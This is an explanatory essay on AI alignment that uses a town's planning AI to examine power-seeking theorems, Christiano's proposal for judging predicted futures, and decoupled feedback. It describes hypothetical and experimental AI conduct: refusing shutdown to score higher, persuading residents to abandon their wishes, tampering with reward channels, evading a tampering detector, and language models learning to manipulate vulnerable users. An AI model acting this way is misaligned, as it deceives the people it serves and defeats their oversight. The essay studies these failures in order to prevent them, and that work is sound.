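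The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues leave imperfect agents, and worlds the agent can only partly observe, to future work. The symmetry the theorems require can fail when chance affects the world in irregular ways. Turner and colleagues also describe a world in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. "Most" here means counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers may be much more likely to choose some than others.

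*The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise stresses that the theorem applies to most reward functions, not all, and warns against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. It also describes a 2022 extension by Turner and Tadepalli, which replaces optimal agents with a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect to many different goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies. These extensions make the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of optimal agents, but they still describe tendencies across many goals and don't predict what any one AI will do.

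We know without a theorem that the town's AI would gather resources, because its goal is known and the incentive is 0.5. The theorem also implies that the residents could learn almost nothing about whether the AI is on their side from seeing it gather them. Even if they watched it buy water for nine years, an AI with nearly any other long-term goal might have done the same.

The result about being switched off applies more directly. Suppose that in year three of gather, the residents want to turn the AI off. If it lets them, it can meet none of their ten wishes in year ten and scores 0. If it refuses, they may have an eleventh wish in year ten, to be able to turn it off. The AI would then meet eight of eleven wishes and score about 0.73, so under the simple rule it should refuse. The delegation chain gives the residents some protection, because the Ruth of year three could decline to trust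 anyone from a future where the AI had ignored her. But that helps only if the AI gives her refusal enough weight to outweigh the flood wall and everything else people want in year ten combined.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises a similar worry without relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function. He hypothesises that suitably intelligent agents that plan strategically will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI seeking power might work against the people trying to stop it.

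He builds this into an argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first two are that by 2070 people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of the systems with this flaw will seek power and cause enormous damage, which he suggests means more than a trillion dollars in total. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and the sixth is that the loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%, an estimate he calls subjective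 and highly unstable. By May 2022 he put it at more than 10%.

The town's AI would have all the abilities in Carlsmith's first premise, because the proposal needs an AI that plans far ahead and understands how influence would help it reach its goals. His concern is about AIs that seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, whereas here the designers intend the AI to gather resources. But if there were a mistake in the score, the AI would use a decade's worth of money, land and water to pursue the wrong goal.

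### Resources held for later

Christiano responds to this danger by proposing that the AI gather resources on people's behalf and that people decide later how to use them. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* adds that people should also decide when and how AI gets involved in working out their values. Otherwise, competitive pressure may determine this, for example by leading somebody to deploy an AI in a hurry and accept whatever it does to people's values.

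Holding resources for people answers the objection that gathering is bad in itself. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance also gathers money, and nobody minds if the child eventually gets it. But a trustee has to hand the money over on a fixed date, and the rule for backing up sets no such date. Suppose that spending the reserve in year ten would meet five wishes that year, but keeping it would let the AI meet six in year twenty. An AI that adds up the wishes met over both years would keep it. In year twenty it could find an equally good reason to wait until year thirty. The reply works only if the AI eventually has to spend the reserve on the residents' wishes and the residents can say when.

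They would also need to check that the AI is holding the resources for them. Ruth could use narrow ELK to find out who owns the water rights, which is a plain fact. It is less clear that she could use it to find out whether the AI would give up those rights after a vote, because the vote may never happen.

The resources an AI gathers for one town may also be taken from another. If the next town has the same kind of AI, the two will compete for the same river, and one town may get its 0.8 by leaving the other with 0.3. The strategy-stealing assumption is about people competing with unaligned AI, so it offers little help when both sides are people. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from others.

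Finally, the reply assumes that the AI will meet the residents' wishes by giving them what they ask for, but persuading them not to want a flood wall might be much cheaper than building one.

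## Why not let the people in each future say how good it is?

Suppose the town's AI also considers a third ten-year plan, "persuade". Under this plan it sells the river rights in year one and spends the money on advertisements, friendly newspaper columns and school visits that encourage residents to like brown lawns and short showers. By year ten the AI can meet only one of the ten wishes in the earlier example, longer library hours. But the residents have given up those wishes. They would ask for just three small things, such as fresh paint on the bandstand, and the AI could provide all three.

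The rule for backing up compares futures by the share of people's wishes that the AI could meet in each, but it doesn't specify whose wishes count. The persuade future scores three out of three, or 1.0, by the wishes of its inhabitants. An evaluator from outside that future, who still wants the original ten things, would score it one out of ten, or 0.1.

| Plan | Score by its own inhabitants | Score by an outside evaluator |
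|---|---|---|
| Gather | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Idle | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Persuade | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the people in each future score it, the persuade plan scores highest, so the AI drops the other two plans and sells the river. If the outside evaluator scores all three futures, the gather plan scores highest, so the AI drops persuade and idle and keeps the river.

The campaign doesn't have to be certain to work. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and residents would score their town 0.1 if it failed. Persuade then has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.9p, which is above 0.8 whenever p is above 7/9, or about 78%.

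The AI could also combine persuasion with a good plan. Under gather, it can't provide warmer winters or end quarrels between neighbours. If it talked the residents out of those two wishes, it would meet all eight remaining wishes, and its score would rise from 0.8 to 1.0. This seems harmless, and a sensible friend might give the same advice about the weather, but the rule would give the AI just as much credit for talking people out of wanting a flood wall.

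Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, relate failures of this kind to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Contented residents are usually a sign that a town is doing well, but they are a much weaker sign if an AI has spent ten years trying to make them contented by any available means.

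### Do AI systems learn to manipulate their judges?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes growing interest in training language models on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up. These users are like the people in a predicted future, because the conversation they rate may already have influenced them.

Williams and Carroll trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of the models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to give the highly rated ones. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the ratings, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

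Manipulation this selective is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads twenty randomly chosen conversations has about a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98 to the power of 20). The town's AI could manipulate only the few residents who keep asking for a flood wall.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examines what "gameable" simulated users reward. A score for harmful behaviour didn't fully explain their ratings, and simple features of the wording helped predict them. Users who wanted encouragement rated responses lower if they hedged or deflected and higher if they asked questions. In another setting, ratings depended mostly on how well the response agreed with the user's beliefs, and refusals and caution lowered them. These patterns come from the responses the models happened to produce, so they may not cover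 everything such users would reward. But they suggest how a model could become manipulative without any instruction to deceive, since each round of training on ratings from users who dislike warnings would make warnings a little rarer.

This training is only partly like long-range planning. A model in these experiments tries a tactic, a simulated user rates it, and training makes the tactic more or less common. The town's AI would instead search through predicted futures, so it could discover persuasion without having tried it on anyone, and the campaign could last for years. The experiments are good evidence that training can make a model manipulative when the model can influence its judges, even without a ten-year plan. They are weaker evidence about how well a ten-year campaign would work on a real town, since a simulated user may be easier or harder to influence than a person.

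*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on manipulation in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with an AI about public policy, finance or health. The researchers attached real stakes to some of the decisions. They measured how far a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how far it changes what people believe and do (its efficacy).

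The town would need to measure both changes in residents' wishes and the AI's use of manipulative tactics. If a resident stops asking for a flood wall, the change in her wishes looks the same whether the AI manipulated her or she read a good report on flood risk. Checking for manipulative tactics would help tell these cases apart, but it could miss a campaign of thousands of pleasant advertisements, none of which looks manipulative by itself.

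### Asking somebody who lives elsewhere

Decoupled feedback removes the reward for changing the inhabitants' minds by giving the judgement to somebody else:

inhabitants' score of f = share of the wishes of people in f that the AI could meet in f

decoupled score of f = share of the wishes of evaluator e that the AI could meet in f, where e does not live in f

A campaign inside future f can raise the first number by changing what people there want. It can't raise the second this way, because e never saw the campaign.

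The evaluator has to learn about a future she doesn't live in. Christiano and colleagues suggest that she talk to today's AI about what it predicts there, as people in their diamond example look at predicted footage and ask questions about it. They expect serious complications, particularly because what she wants may differ from what everyone in the future she is judging wants. Suppose people in one dry future come to love their gravel gardens without any campaign. An evaluator who likes green lawns might rate that future lower for no good reason. Christiano and colleagues still think the basic idea can probably work.

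Decoupled feedback overlaps with judging *before the fact*, in which a person evaluates a predicted result before anyone carries out the plan. Judging *after the fact* means that somebody who has lived with the result evaluates it, even if the AI only predicts that evaluation. For example, an AI that predicts in year zero what a resident of year ten would say about her own town is using a judgement after the fact.

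A judgement made before a plan is carried out is automatically decoupled, because the plan can't yet have influenced the judge. But a judge who lives in one future can also be decoupled if she judges a different one. For example, someone living in year ten of the "gather" plan could judge the future under "persuade". This would work only if she didn't rate her own future higher just because she lived in it.

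### Why a second viewpoint helps

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this mathematically. They consider an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true reward:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The corruption function C_s describes how state s distorts the reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it always observes the maximum reward there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes in the kitchen can show that the shower reading is wrong. The same problem arises in the persuaded town if the only people judging it are those the AI has persuaded.

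The agent can't solve this just by being clever. If corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states and letting the agent move freely between states. Even so, they construct cases where an agent that tries to infer the true reward does as badly as one that pursues the observed reward. With a hundred risky states, either agent could lose 99% of the reward available per step.

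Extra viewpoints can solve the problem. Suppose there are two towns, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If each town reports only its own reward, and the reports are 0 and 1, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If instead each town reports on both, and both report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both towns to be corrupt.

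More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every state's true reward if each state can be observed either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the reports must be right. For example, five reports are enough if two states are corrupt.

This result supports decoupled feedback, but two of its assumptions fit the town poorly. The first is that every uncorrupted observer reports the same true reward. A farmer and a shopkeeper may disagree about a future even if nobody has manipulated either of them, and the result of a majority vote would then depend on how many farmers there are. The second is that there is a known limit on the number of corrupt states. If the AI searches hard for futures with contented inhabitants, it may end up comparing mostly futures in which somebody has manipulated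 the inhabitants. Everitt and colleagues say that mistakes by human evaluators probably need different assumptions from faulty sensors.

### An experiment with apples and blocks

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an imagined case much like persuade. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and learns to make the user easier to satisfy, perhaps by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings.

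Their remedy is decoupled approval. At each step the agent takes one action and receives a rating of a second, drawn separately from the same policy. Training then uses the rating to change how likely the agent is to choose the second action.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, the average ratings are:

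working = 1

tampering = 0 + 10 = 10

Training would therefore favour tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent has tampered in half of the cases where it asks about working, and in half of the cases where it asks about tampering:

working = 1 + ½ × 10 = 6

tampering = 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

Tampering now inflates both ratings equally, so working keeps its advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, it does not change the average update in policy gradients, a standard training method.

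Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best by collecting the small ones first. The program stores the feedback given to the agent as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

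| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows are for policy gradients. With Q-learning, another training method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. All the figures are averages over two training runs.

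The penalty failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which let it tamper without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. An AI that loses points whenever somebody detects manipulation could similarly learn to hide it better.

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement, from 78% to 18%, came before decoupling. The approval-trained agents chose each action only by its rating, so they had no reason to walk across the room to create a chance to tamper later. The town's AI can't be limited to the next action in this way, because it has to plan ten years ahead.

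The approval in the experiment was also unusually good. It came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so it reflected each action's long-term effects. Nobody has a comparable network for judging towns.

The proof's assumption is a further limitation. Suppose tampering raises only its own rating, not the rating of working. The average ratings under decoupled approval are then 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so training favours tampering again. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Persuade is self-aggrandizing because it teaches residents to like the brown lawns it produces.

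A planning AI has one advantage over the agent in the experiment, which has to ask the same supervisor it may just have influenced. The planner can consult a predicted person from a future without any campaign, who has no particular liking for brown lawns.

### When the evaluator takes the inhabitants' word for it

Decoupling stops working if the evaluator repeats the inhabitants' verdict. Suppose the AI shows Ruth, in year zero, a prediction of year ten under persuade. People have new machines and new customs, and they argue about politics in terms she has never heard. She can't tell whether this is a good way to live, but everyone looks happy, so she gives it a high score. She gives that score before the AI acts, but she bases it on the opinion of people judging afterward, so persuade gets 1.0 again.

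The same thing can happen through the evidence Ruth receives. If she sees camera footage of meals, beds and taps, the AI would have to tamper with the cameras or hire actors to fool her, and narrow ELK is supposed to expose such tricks. But if she mainly reads reports by the residents, anything that changed their opinions will also change the reports. In the extreme case, the AI predicts only what the residents will write about their town, so Ruth reads "ten out of ten" and has nothing left to evaluate.

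An evaluator from another future doesn't necessarily help. A resident of year ten under gather might find the persuaded town as strange as Ruth does and, like her, take its inhabitants' word for how good it is.

Christiano agrees that merely deferring to later people about how good things are would bring the problem back, and that realistic futures are far too complicated for people today to judge. But he thinks his proposal requires much easier judgements, because each person in the delegation chain judges only the near future, and the later ones have had time to learn.

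Christiano imagines these judges deciding what they want to be influenced by, using something like a list of approved influences, so they would not have to recognise manipulation. They would also go on eating ordinary food and living fairly ordinary lives, which limits how an AI could change them without their noticing.

This is a good answer to the strangeness of year ten, but it doesn't help much against slow persuasion. Suppose the campaign removes one of the ten original wishes each year. The resident of year zero, who has all ten, sees that her successor in year one has nine and is otherwise healthy and cheerful. People often change their minds about one thing in a year, so she approves. Her successor approves of someone with eight, and so on, until the residents of year ten have none left. Every judgement was decoupled, since no one judged her own year.

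A list of approved influences would prevent this only if the campaign stayed off the list. Residents would surely approve of the local newspaper, and the AI could place its columns there. Christiano acknowledges a related problem that Wei Dai has often raised. People form their views through social life, where they also compete to influence one another, so it may be hard to separate the influences they want from AI-assisted manipulation. Christiano isn't very confident that people would handle this well, even if nobody had to worry about the AI's own goals.

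### The ten-second advertisement

Someone other than the town's own AI could also do the persuading. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has carefully chosen to get more paperclips made. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. They can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI scores futures by what this person believes after long reflection, it will conclude that the advertisement did a lot of good.

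Narrow ELK doesn't detect manipulation this subtle, so Christiano and colleagues rely instead on it being rare unless somebody selects for it.

Before watching anything, the person has no strong preference between this advertisement and many others. So there are many possible versions of the person, each of whom saw a different advertisement, and all of them look equally trustworthy beforehand. Almost all of them think that a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI can use their average opinion:

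score of an outcome = average of u(h, outcome) over every version h who looked equally good beforehand

Here u(h, outcome) is how highly version h would rate the outcome. Suppose Ruth might see any one of a thousand advertisements. After any of 999 of them, she would rate a valley full of paperclip factories 0.1 and an ordinary valley 0.8. After the remaining one, she would rate the factories 1.0 and the ordinary valley 0. On average the factories score about 0.10 and the ordinary valley about 0.80, so the AI doesn't build the factories, even if nobody knows which advertisement was manipulative or how it worked.

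The method would fail if manipulation were common. With these ratings, the factories would win if more than 7/17 (about 41%) of the advertisements had the same effect on Ruth.

Everitt and colleagues prove a result that also depends on bad cases being rare. They consider an agent that picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough, the agent loses at most about 6% of the reward it could have had. Random choice helps because the states with the highest observed rewards are the most likely to be corrupt. Averaging over many Ruths similarly stops one extreme Ruth from deciding the result.

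### What else might the marketer have done?

To take the average, the AI has to decide which advertisements to include. This is fairly easy when the AI is choosing between its own actions, because it already predicts the consequences of each one. But it also has to include the marketer's possible actions, which are harder to deal with.

Suppose the marketer is another AI that has tested a thousand advertisements and found the one that works on Ruth. The town's AI might correctly predict that the marketer is 99% likely to show her that one. If it weighted each version of Ruth by her probability, nearly all the weight would go to the Ruth who loves paperclips, and the average would favour the factories. To avoid this, the town's AI has to give more weight to advertisements that the marketer could have shown but almost certainly wouldn't.

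Counterfactuals are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that counterfactuals about other agents will remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow ELK. These agents include future copies of the AI, which will also be choosing between several options. Christiano and colleagues had seen no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't say whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

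The town's AI may also know less than the marketer. If it doesn't know that anyone is trying to manipulate Ruth, it can't protect her. More likely, it knows that a clever marketer is trying to but can't tell which advertisements the marketer considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that this general knowledge would be enough. An AI that can predict roughly where the marketer's efforts will lead might also be able to predict roughly what Ruth would think without them. They call this plausible but far from certain.

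The AI may be able to detect manipulation in simple cases. If it knows that the marketer wants paperclips, and that Ruth has no interest in them now, it can guess that the marketer caused her sudden passion for paperclips five years later. But a marketer who wanted the town to sell its river could make Ruth a little more worried about taxes and a little less worried about drought. Many people form those opinions on their own, so the AI would have much less evidence that the marketer had influenced her.

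### When the unusual result is the right one

Averaging can also go wrong without any manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think clearly only in air of a certain composition and pressure. After a slight change in the air, people would seem fine at first but slowly go mad. By the time anything was obviously wrong, their lives would be so different from ours that an observer today might not recognise the problem.

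Suppose the AI considers a hundred mixtures of gases. In ordinary air people stay sane, but in the other ninety-nine they eventually go mad and reach the same strange conclusion. The average then favours that conclusion, and the sane people look like victims of a rare manipulation. The sane people are right, even though they are outnumbered in the same way as the version that was wrong in the advertisement example.

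Christiano and colleagues respond by treating the average as only a presumption that other arguments can overrule. In this case, the AI could argue that ordinary air is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived, so it is most likely to let them think well. The AI wouldn't need to know why the other mixtures cause madness. If it couldn't tell which changes were dangerous, it could protect people from some of them, or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. Christiano and colleagues see this as a general danger of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem in itself.

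The AI has to compare each situation with the conditions that people are used to, even when the present situation is already abnormal. It should not simply prefer whatever would happen if it did nothing, because the marketer would still show Ruth the advertisement.

This works well for air, because people have breathed much the same mixture throughout their history. It works less well for advertising. Ruth has seen advertisements all her life, so a campaign of ordinary-looking ones would count as familiar. But a new course at the town's school on recognising manipulation might count as a strange influence, and the AI could end up protecting her from it.

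## What happens if people favour the future they already live in?

Decoupled feedback needs an evaluator who understands year ten but doesn't live in the future she is scoring. Someone alive today lives in neither "gather" nor "idle", but she can't judge year ten well. An evaluator from year ten could judge it better, but she already lives in one future, and if the AI asks her to compare several, hers may be among them. Christiano worried that people would look for any sign that a future is theirs and prefer it. This is *own-future preference*, an evaluator's tendency to rate a future above others just because she lives in it.

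He raised this problem in brackets at the end of a reply to Wei Dai, but it threatens the whole proposal. If people strongly favour the future they already live in, the AI loses its reason to gather resources, and he saw no way to restore that reason without rewarding manipulation again.

### A complaint that nobody makes

Under plan C, the AI got the town's water in year two by driving farmers off their land. Imagine that in year ten a teacher called Omar finds the eviction notices in the town archive. He thinks the AI was wrong to evict the farmers, and he wishes it hadn't.

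But Omar also knows how the AI plans. If he complains, the AI may drop plan C, and then his marriage and his two children belong to a future that never happens. So when the AI asks whether he is happy with what it has done for the town, he says yes. His neighbours have seen the notices too, and they say the same.

In year zero, the AI predicts all of this, and predicts that the town will have plenty of water and no complaints. It has no reason to unwind plan C, because unwinding depends on somebody in year ten objecting to what happened in year two. It can therefore treat the farmers arbitrarily badly, as long as the people who find out later like their lives too much to object. Christiano thought this problem was more specific to his approach than some other problems he mentioned.

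The same silence removes the AI's reason to save, since residents of idle may hide their wish for a flood wall.

Omar is lying, which may be the easier case to fix. The AI doesn't have to take his predicted words at face value. People can understand the difference between saying he is content because he is and saying it because he is afraid of losing his children, so a solution to narrow ELK might expose the lie. But own-future preference can also be sincere. Another resident might read the same notices, think about her own life, and conclude that plan C is the best future on offer, and the same solution would correctly report that she means it.

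### What a bonus does to the ten wishes

The simplest way to model the preference is as a bonus, b, that an evaluator adds to her own future:

rating of her own future = s(f) + b

rating of any other future = s(f)

Here s(f) is the score the evaluator would give future f if she lived somewhere else. Gather scores 0.8, idle 0.3 and persuade 0.1 by the ten original wishes. If she lives in idle, she gives it 0.3 + b, which lowers the incentive to gather from 0.5 to 0.5 − b, so idle beats gather once b is above 0.5. If she lived in gather instead, the incentive would be 0.5 + b. The AI's decision about the river may therefore depend on where its evaluator lives.

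The AI could go back to asking each future's own inhabitants. If everyone adds the same bonus, the bonuses cancel and gather again beats idle by 0.5. But the residents of persuade, who have given up most of their wishes, score their town 1.0 + b, and persuade beats gather by 0.2. With b = 0.6, the scores are:

| Who scores | Gather | Idle | Persuade | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no own-future preference | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Gather |
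| Someone who lives in idle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Idle |
| Each future's own inhabitants | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Persuade |

This is the bind Christiano described. Decoupling keeps persuade from winning but lets idle win, and giving it up does the reverse.

The table treats b as fixed, but the AI could change it. If an evaluator in idle had a bonus of 0.4, idle would lose to gather by 0.1. Town festivals and flattering history lessons might raise her bonus to 0.6, and idle would then win with its reservoir still empty. Decoupled feedback was supposed to remove the AI's incentive to change what inhabitants think, but own-future preference restores it because the evaluator is also an inhabitant.

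### The button that nobody presses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, imagined a simpler machine for rejecting bad futures in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If a reset is 99% likely after heads and 1% likely after tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times as often as heads. In the story, a future that would end in a reset never happens, so resetting doesn't kill anyone. Backing up doesn't kill anyone either, because the AI drops only predictions.

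A man in a wheelchair uses the Pump to get his mother out of a burning building. The Pump can't understand English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has a Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, which ought to rule out any future the user would hate, but a burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button.

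The Pump makes the beam more likely to kill him, because it favours futures in which nobody presses the button, and a dead man can't press it. He also wouldn't press it if he never heard about the explosion, or if somebody had persuaded him that it was for the best. Or he might be horrified by it but unwilling to lose the life he had built in the years since.

An invented example shows how much this last case could matter. Suppose the town has a hundred equally likely futures. Ten go well, eighty go badly enough that people press the button, and ten go badly without anyone pressing it. Pressing the button rules out the eighty, so half of the remaining twenty futures are good, up from one in ten. But if people in forty of those eighty futures become too attached to their lives to press it, sixty futures remain and only one in six is good.

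Narrow ELK and decoupled feedback give the town's AI some defence against the other failures, but neither helps when a healthy, well-informed resident doesn't press the button because she loves her life.

### Averaging over people from different futures

If each evaluator favours her own future, a natural repair is for the AI to consult people from several futures and average their ratings, so that the bonuses might cancel. Christiano doesn't discuss this repair.

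Let a share q of the evaluators live in idle and the rest in gather. Everyone has the original ten wishes and the same bonus:

average score of gather = 0.8 + (1 − q)b

average score of idle = 0.3 + qb

gather's lead = 0.5 + (1 − 2q)b

When q is 1/2, the last term disappears and gather leads by 0.5, however strongly people favour their own futures. If nine in ten evaluators live in idle, idle wins once b is above 0.625. If only one in ten does, the error favours gather instead. With b = 0.6, gather would lead by 0.98, and the AI would make far greater sacrifices in the early years than the costly wishes justify.

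An even split also works fairly well when the bonuses are unequal. Idle would win only if its residents' bonus exceeded that of gather's residents by more than 1, the full range of the original scores.

It is hard to decide who should set q. If the AI sets it freely, it can choose the winner by choosing the evaluators. It could instead weight people by how likely their future is, but that likelihood depends on what the AI will do, so the AI's expectation about its own choice can confirm itself. With b = 0.6, an AI that is almost sure it will gather consults almost nobody from idle, finds that gather leads by about 1.1, and gathers. An AI that is almost sure it will idle finds that idle leads by about 0.1, and idles.

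Giving every future equal weight doesn't settle it either, because someone has to decide what counts as one future. The AI might be considering one version of gather and fifty versions of idle that differ only in the bus timetable. If residents of any version of idle feel at home in all fifty, q is 50/51 and idle wins once b is above about 0.52. Counting people instead of futures would give more weight to crowded towns, so the AI could improve a plan's chances by filling the town with newcomers.

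The residents could set the split themselves in year zero by making a short list of plans and taking equal numbers of evaluators from each. This seems the best option, but they would have to check the list for near-duplicates. A bottling company that wanted the river could propose ten slightly different plans that all sell it, and evaluators from those plans could then outnumber the rest.

Averaging also weakens the protection against persuasion. The residents of persuade want only three small things. If the AI could provide all three under gather as well, they would rate gather 1.0 and their own town 1.0 + b. With half the evaluators from each future, gather scores 0.9 + b/2 and persuade scores 0.55 + b/2. Gather's lead falls from 0.7 to 0.35 because half the evaluators no longer want what persuade lacks.

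### Can people tell that the AI is only considering them?

To average ratings, the AI has to ask people living in the idle future about the gather future, and the question may tell them something about their own position. Christiano wanted people indistinguishable from the real ones, partly to keep anyone from deciding that no AI would actually bring about a world like hers and concluding that she must be one of the people responsible for working out the AI's goal.

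Strictly speaking, nobody is in that position. The AI is predicting what somebody would say if the future were real, usually only in outline. But a real person in a strange enough town might still reason this way, and an accurate prediction would have to include it. For example, a resident of idle might know that the town's AI plans ten years ahead and hardly ever makes mistakes. In year ten she sees an empty reservoir in a drought that anyone could have foreseen. She decides that the AI would never have allowed this, so it must only be imagining her town. She might then plead for her town's survival, or stop caring what she says. Neither response would tell the AI what people would want if they really had to live with that reservoir.

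This is a particular problem for backing up, because the futures the AI most needs to reject are ones a good AI wouldn't choose. The people with the most important complaints therefore also have the best evidence that their future is hypothetical. A less reliable AI has less of this problem. If it often makes mistakes, a real town could easily end up with an empty reservoir, so the residents would have less reason to think their future is hypothetical.

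Christiano's preferred question, what people want their own future to look like, reveals little about the AI's purpose, because the AI would ask real residents the same thing. Decoupled feedback requires stranger questions. For example, a resident in year ten might wonder why the AI wants her opinion of a town that kept its river rights, when it is too late for her own town to keep them. The AI could hide its purpose by regularly asking real residents to rate towns that never existed, though this would probably work only until somebody asked what the surveys were for.

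Wei Dai considered a more direct way to consult someone from the far future. The AI could copy that person, put the copy in a virtual environment, explain the situation people face today, and ask for advice. He pointed out that the copy would then know it wasn't living in the real world, which Christiano hoped to avoid.

The copy might well favour her own future too. A copy of someone from idle would remember her street and her friends, and would presumably want them to exist. If the AI left out any memory that showed which future she came from, it would also lose much of what she learned by living there, and that knowledge is its reason for consulting her.

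### Regret about how people made up their minds

Omar objected to something the AI had done, but people can also regret how they reached their own views. Perhaps the town held meetings in year three to decide what it should become, and one loud family did most of the talking. By year ten most residents want factories, but some suspect they would want something else if the quieter people had spoken.

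Christiano thought this kind of regret was basically a problem for any approach, and he seems to be right. Any method that relies on people's conclusions has to handle the case where people conclude that they reasoned badly. They also judge those meetings partly by standards they learned there. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings has a small version of the same problem if the raters later wish they had chosen differently.

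The two kinds of regret are harder to separate than his comment suggests. The AI may have booked the hall and drawn up the agenda, so a complaint about the meetings is partly a complaint about the AI. The residents also have Omar's reason for keeping quiet, since the AI might drop their future if they admitted that the meetings had gone wrong. Own-future preference could therefore make a problem that other approaches also face worse for this proposal. But if residents do speak up, backing up lets the AI use their regret before it books the hall, which many approaches can't do.

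### Do other decoupled schemes suffer more?

Christiano claimed that issues like these are even more severe for many other approaches to defining values. For example, he said, overseers in any version of decoupled reinforcement learning could rate their own world as much better than the alternatives.

Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval could have this problem. Their proof assumes that a distortion raises every rating equally. A preference for one's own future doesn't, because a supervisor raises her rating only when the agent asks about the action that produced the world she lives in.

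To see what would happen, treat gather and idle as two actions, and let p be the chance that the agent chooses gather. The supervisor lives with whichever plan the agent chose:

average rating of gather = 0.8 + pb

average rating of idle = 0.3 + (1 − p)b

gather's lead = 0.5 + (2p − 1)b

This is the averaging formula again, with q = 1 − p, so the agent's behaviour now determines the split. With b = 0.6, gather gets higher ratings than idle only if p is above 1/12. An agent that starts below that gets higher ratings for idle and chooses it more often, which puts still more of its supervisors in idle. Training then pushes it towards idling all the time.

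The weakness is real, but it depends on the supervisor having time to become attached to a particular future. In the experiment, the ratings concerned an agent's next movement, such as one step towards an apple, which is too small a change for anyone to become attached to. Uesato and colleagues also describe an impractical version in which a person rates each proposed action before the agent takes it. She isn't yet living with the result of any proposal, so she can't favour one because she is used to it. For a ten-year plan, though, this means relying on someone at the start who can't judge what the tenth year will be like.

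The framework from Everitt and colleagues, in which states can report on one another, offers a better defence. Their guarantee holds only if a limited number of states give any false reports, so it doesn't apply if every evaluator exaggerates. But the errors from own-future preference are easy to locate, because each evaluator is wrong only about her own future.

The AI could ignore what people say about their own future. A resident of idle would score gather 0.8, a resident of gather would score idle 0.3, and gather would lead by 0.5 for any value of b. For two futures, this seems a better fix than averaging because nobody would have to choose q, and it keeps the decoupling that Christiano feared people would have to give up.

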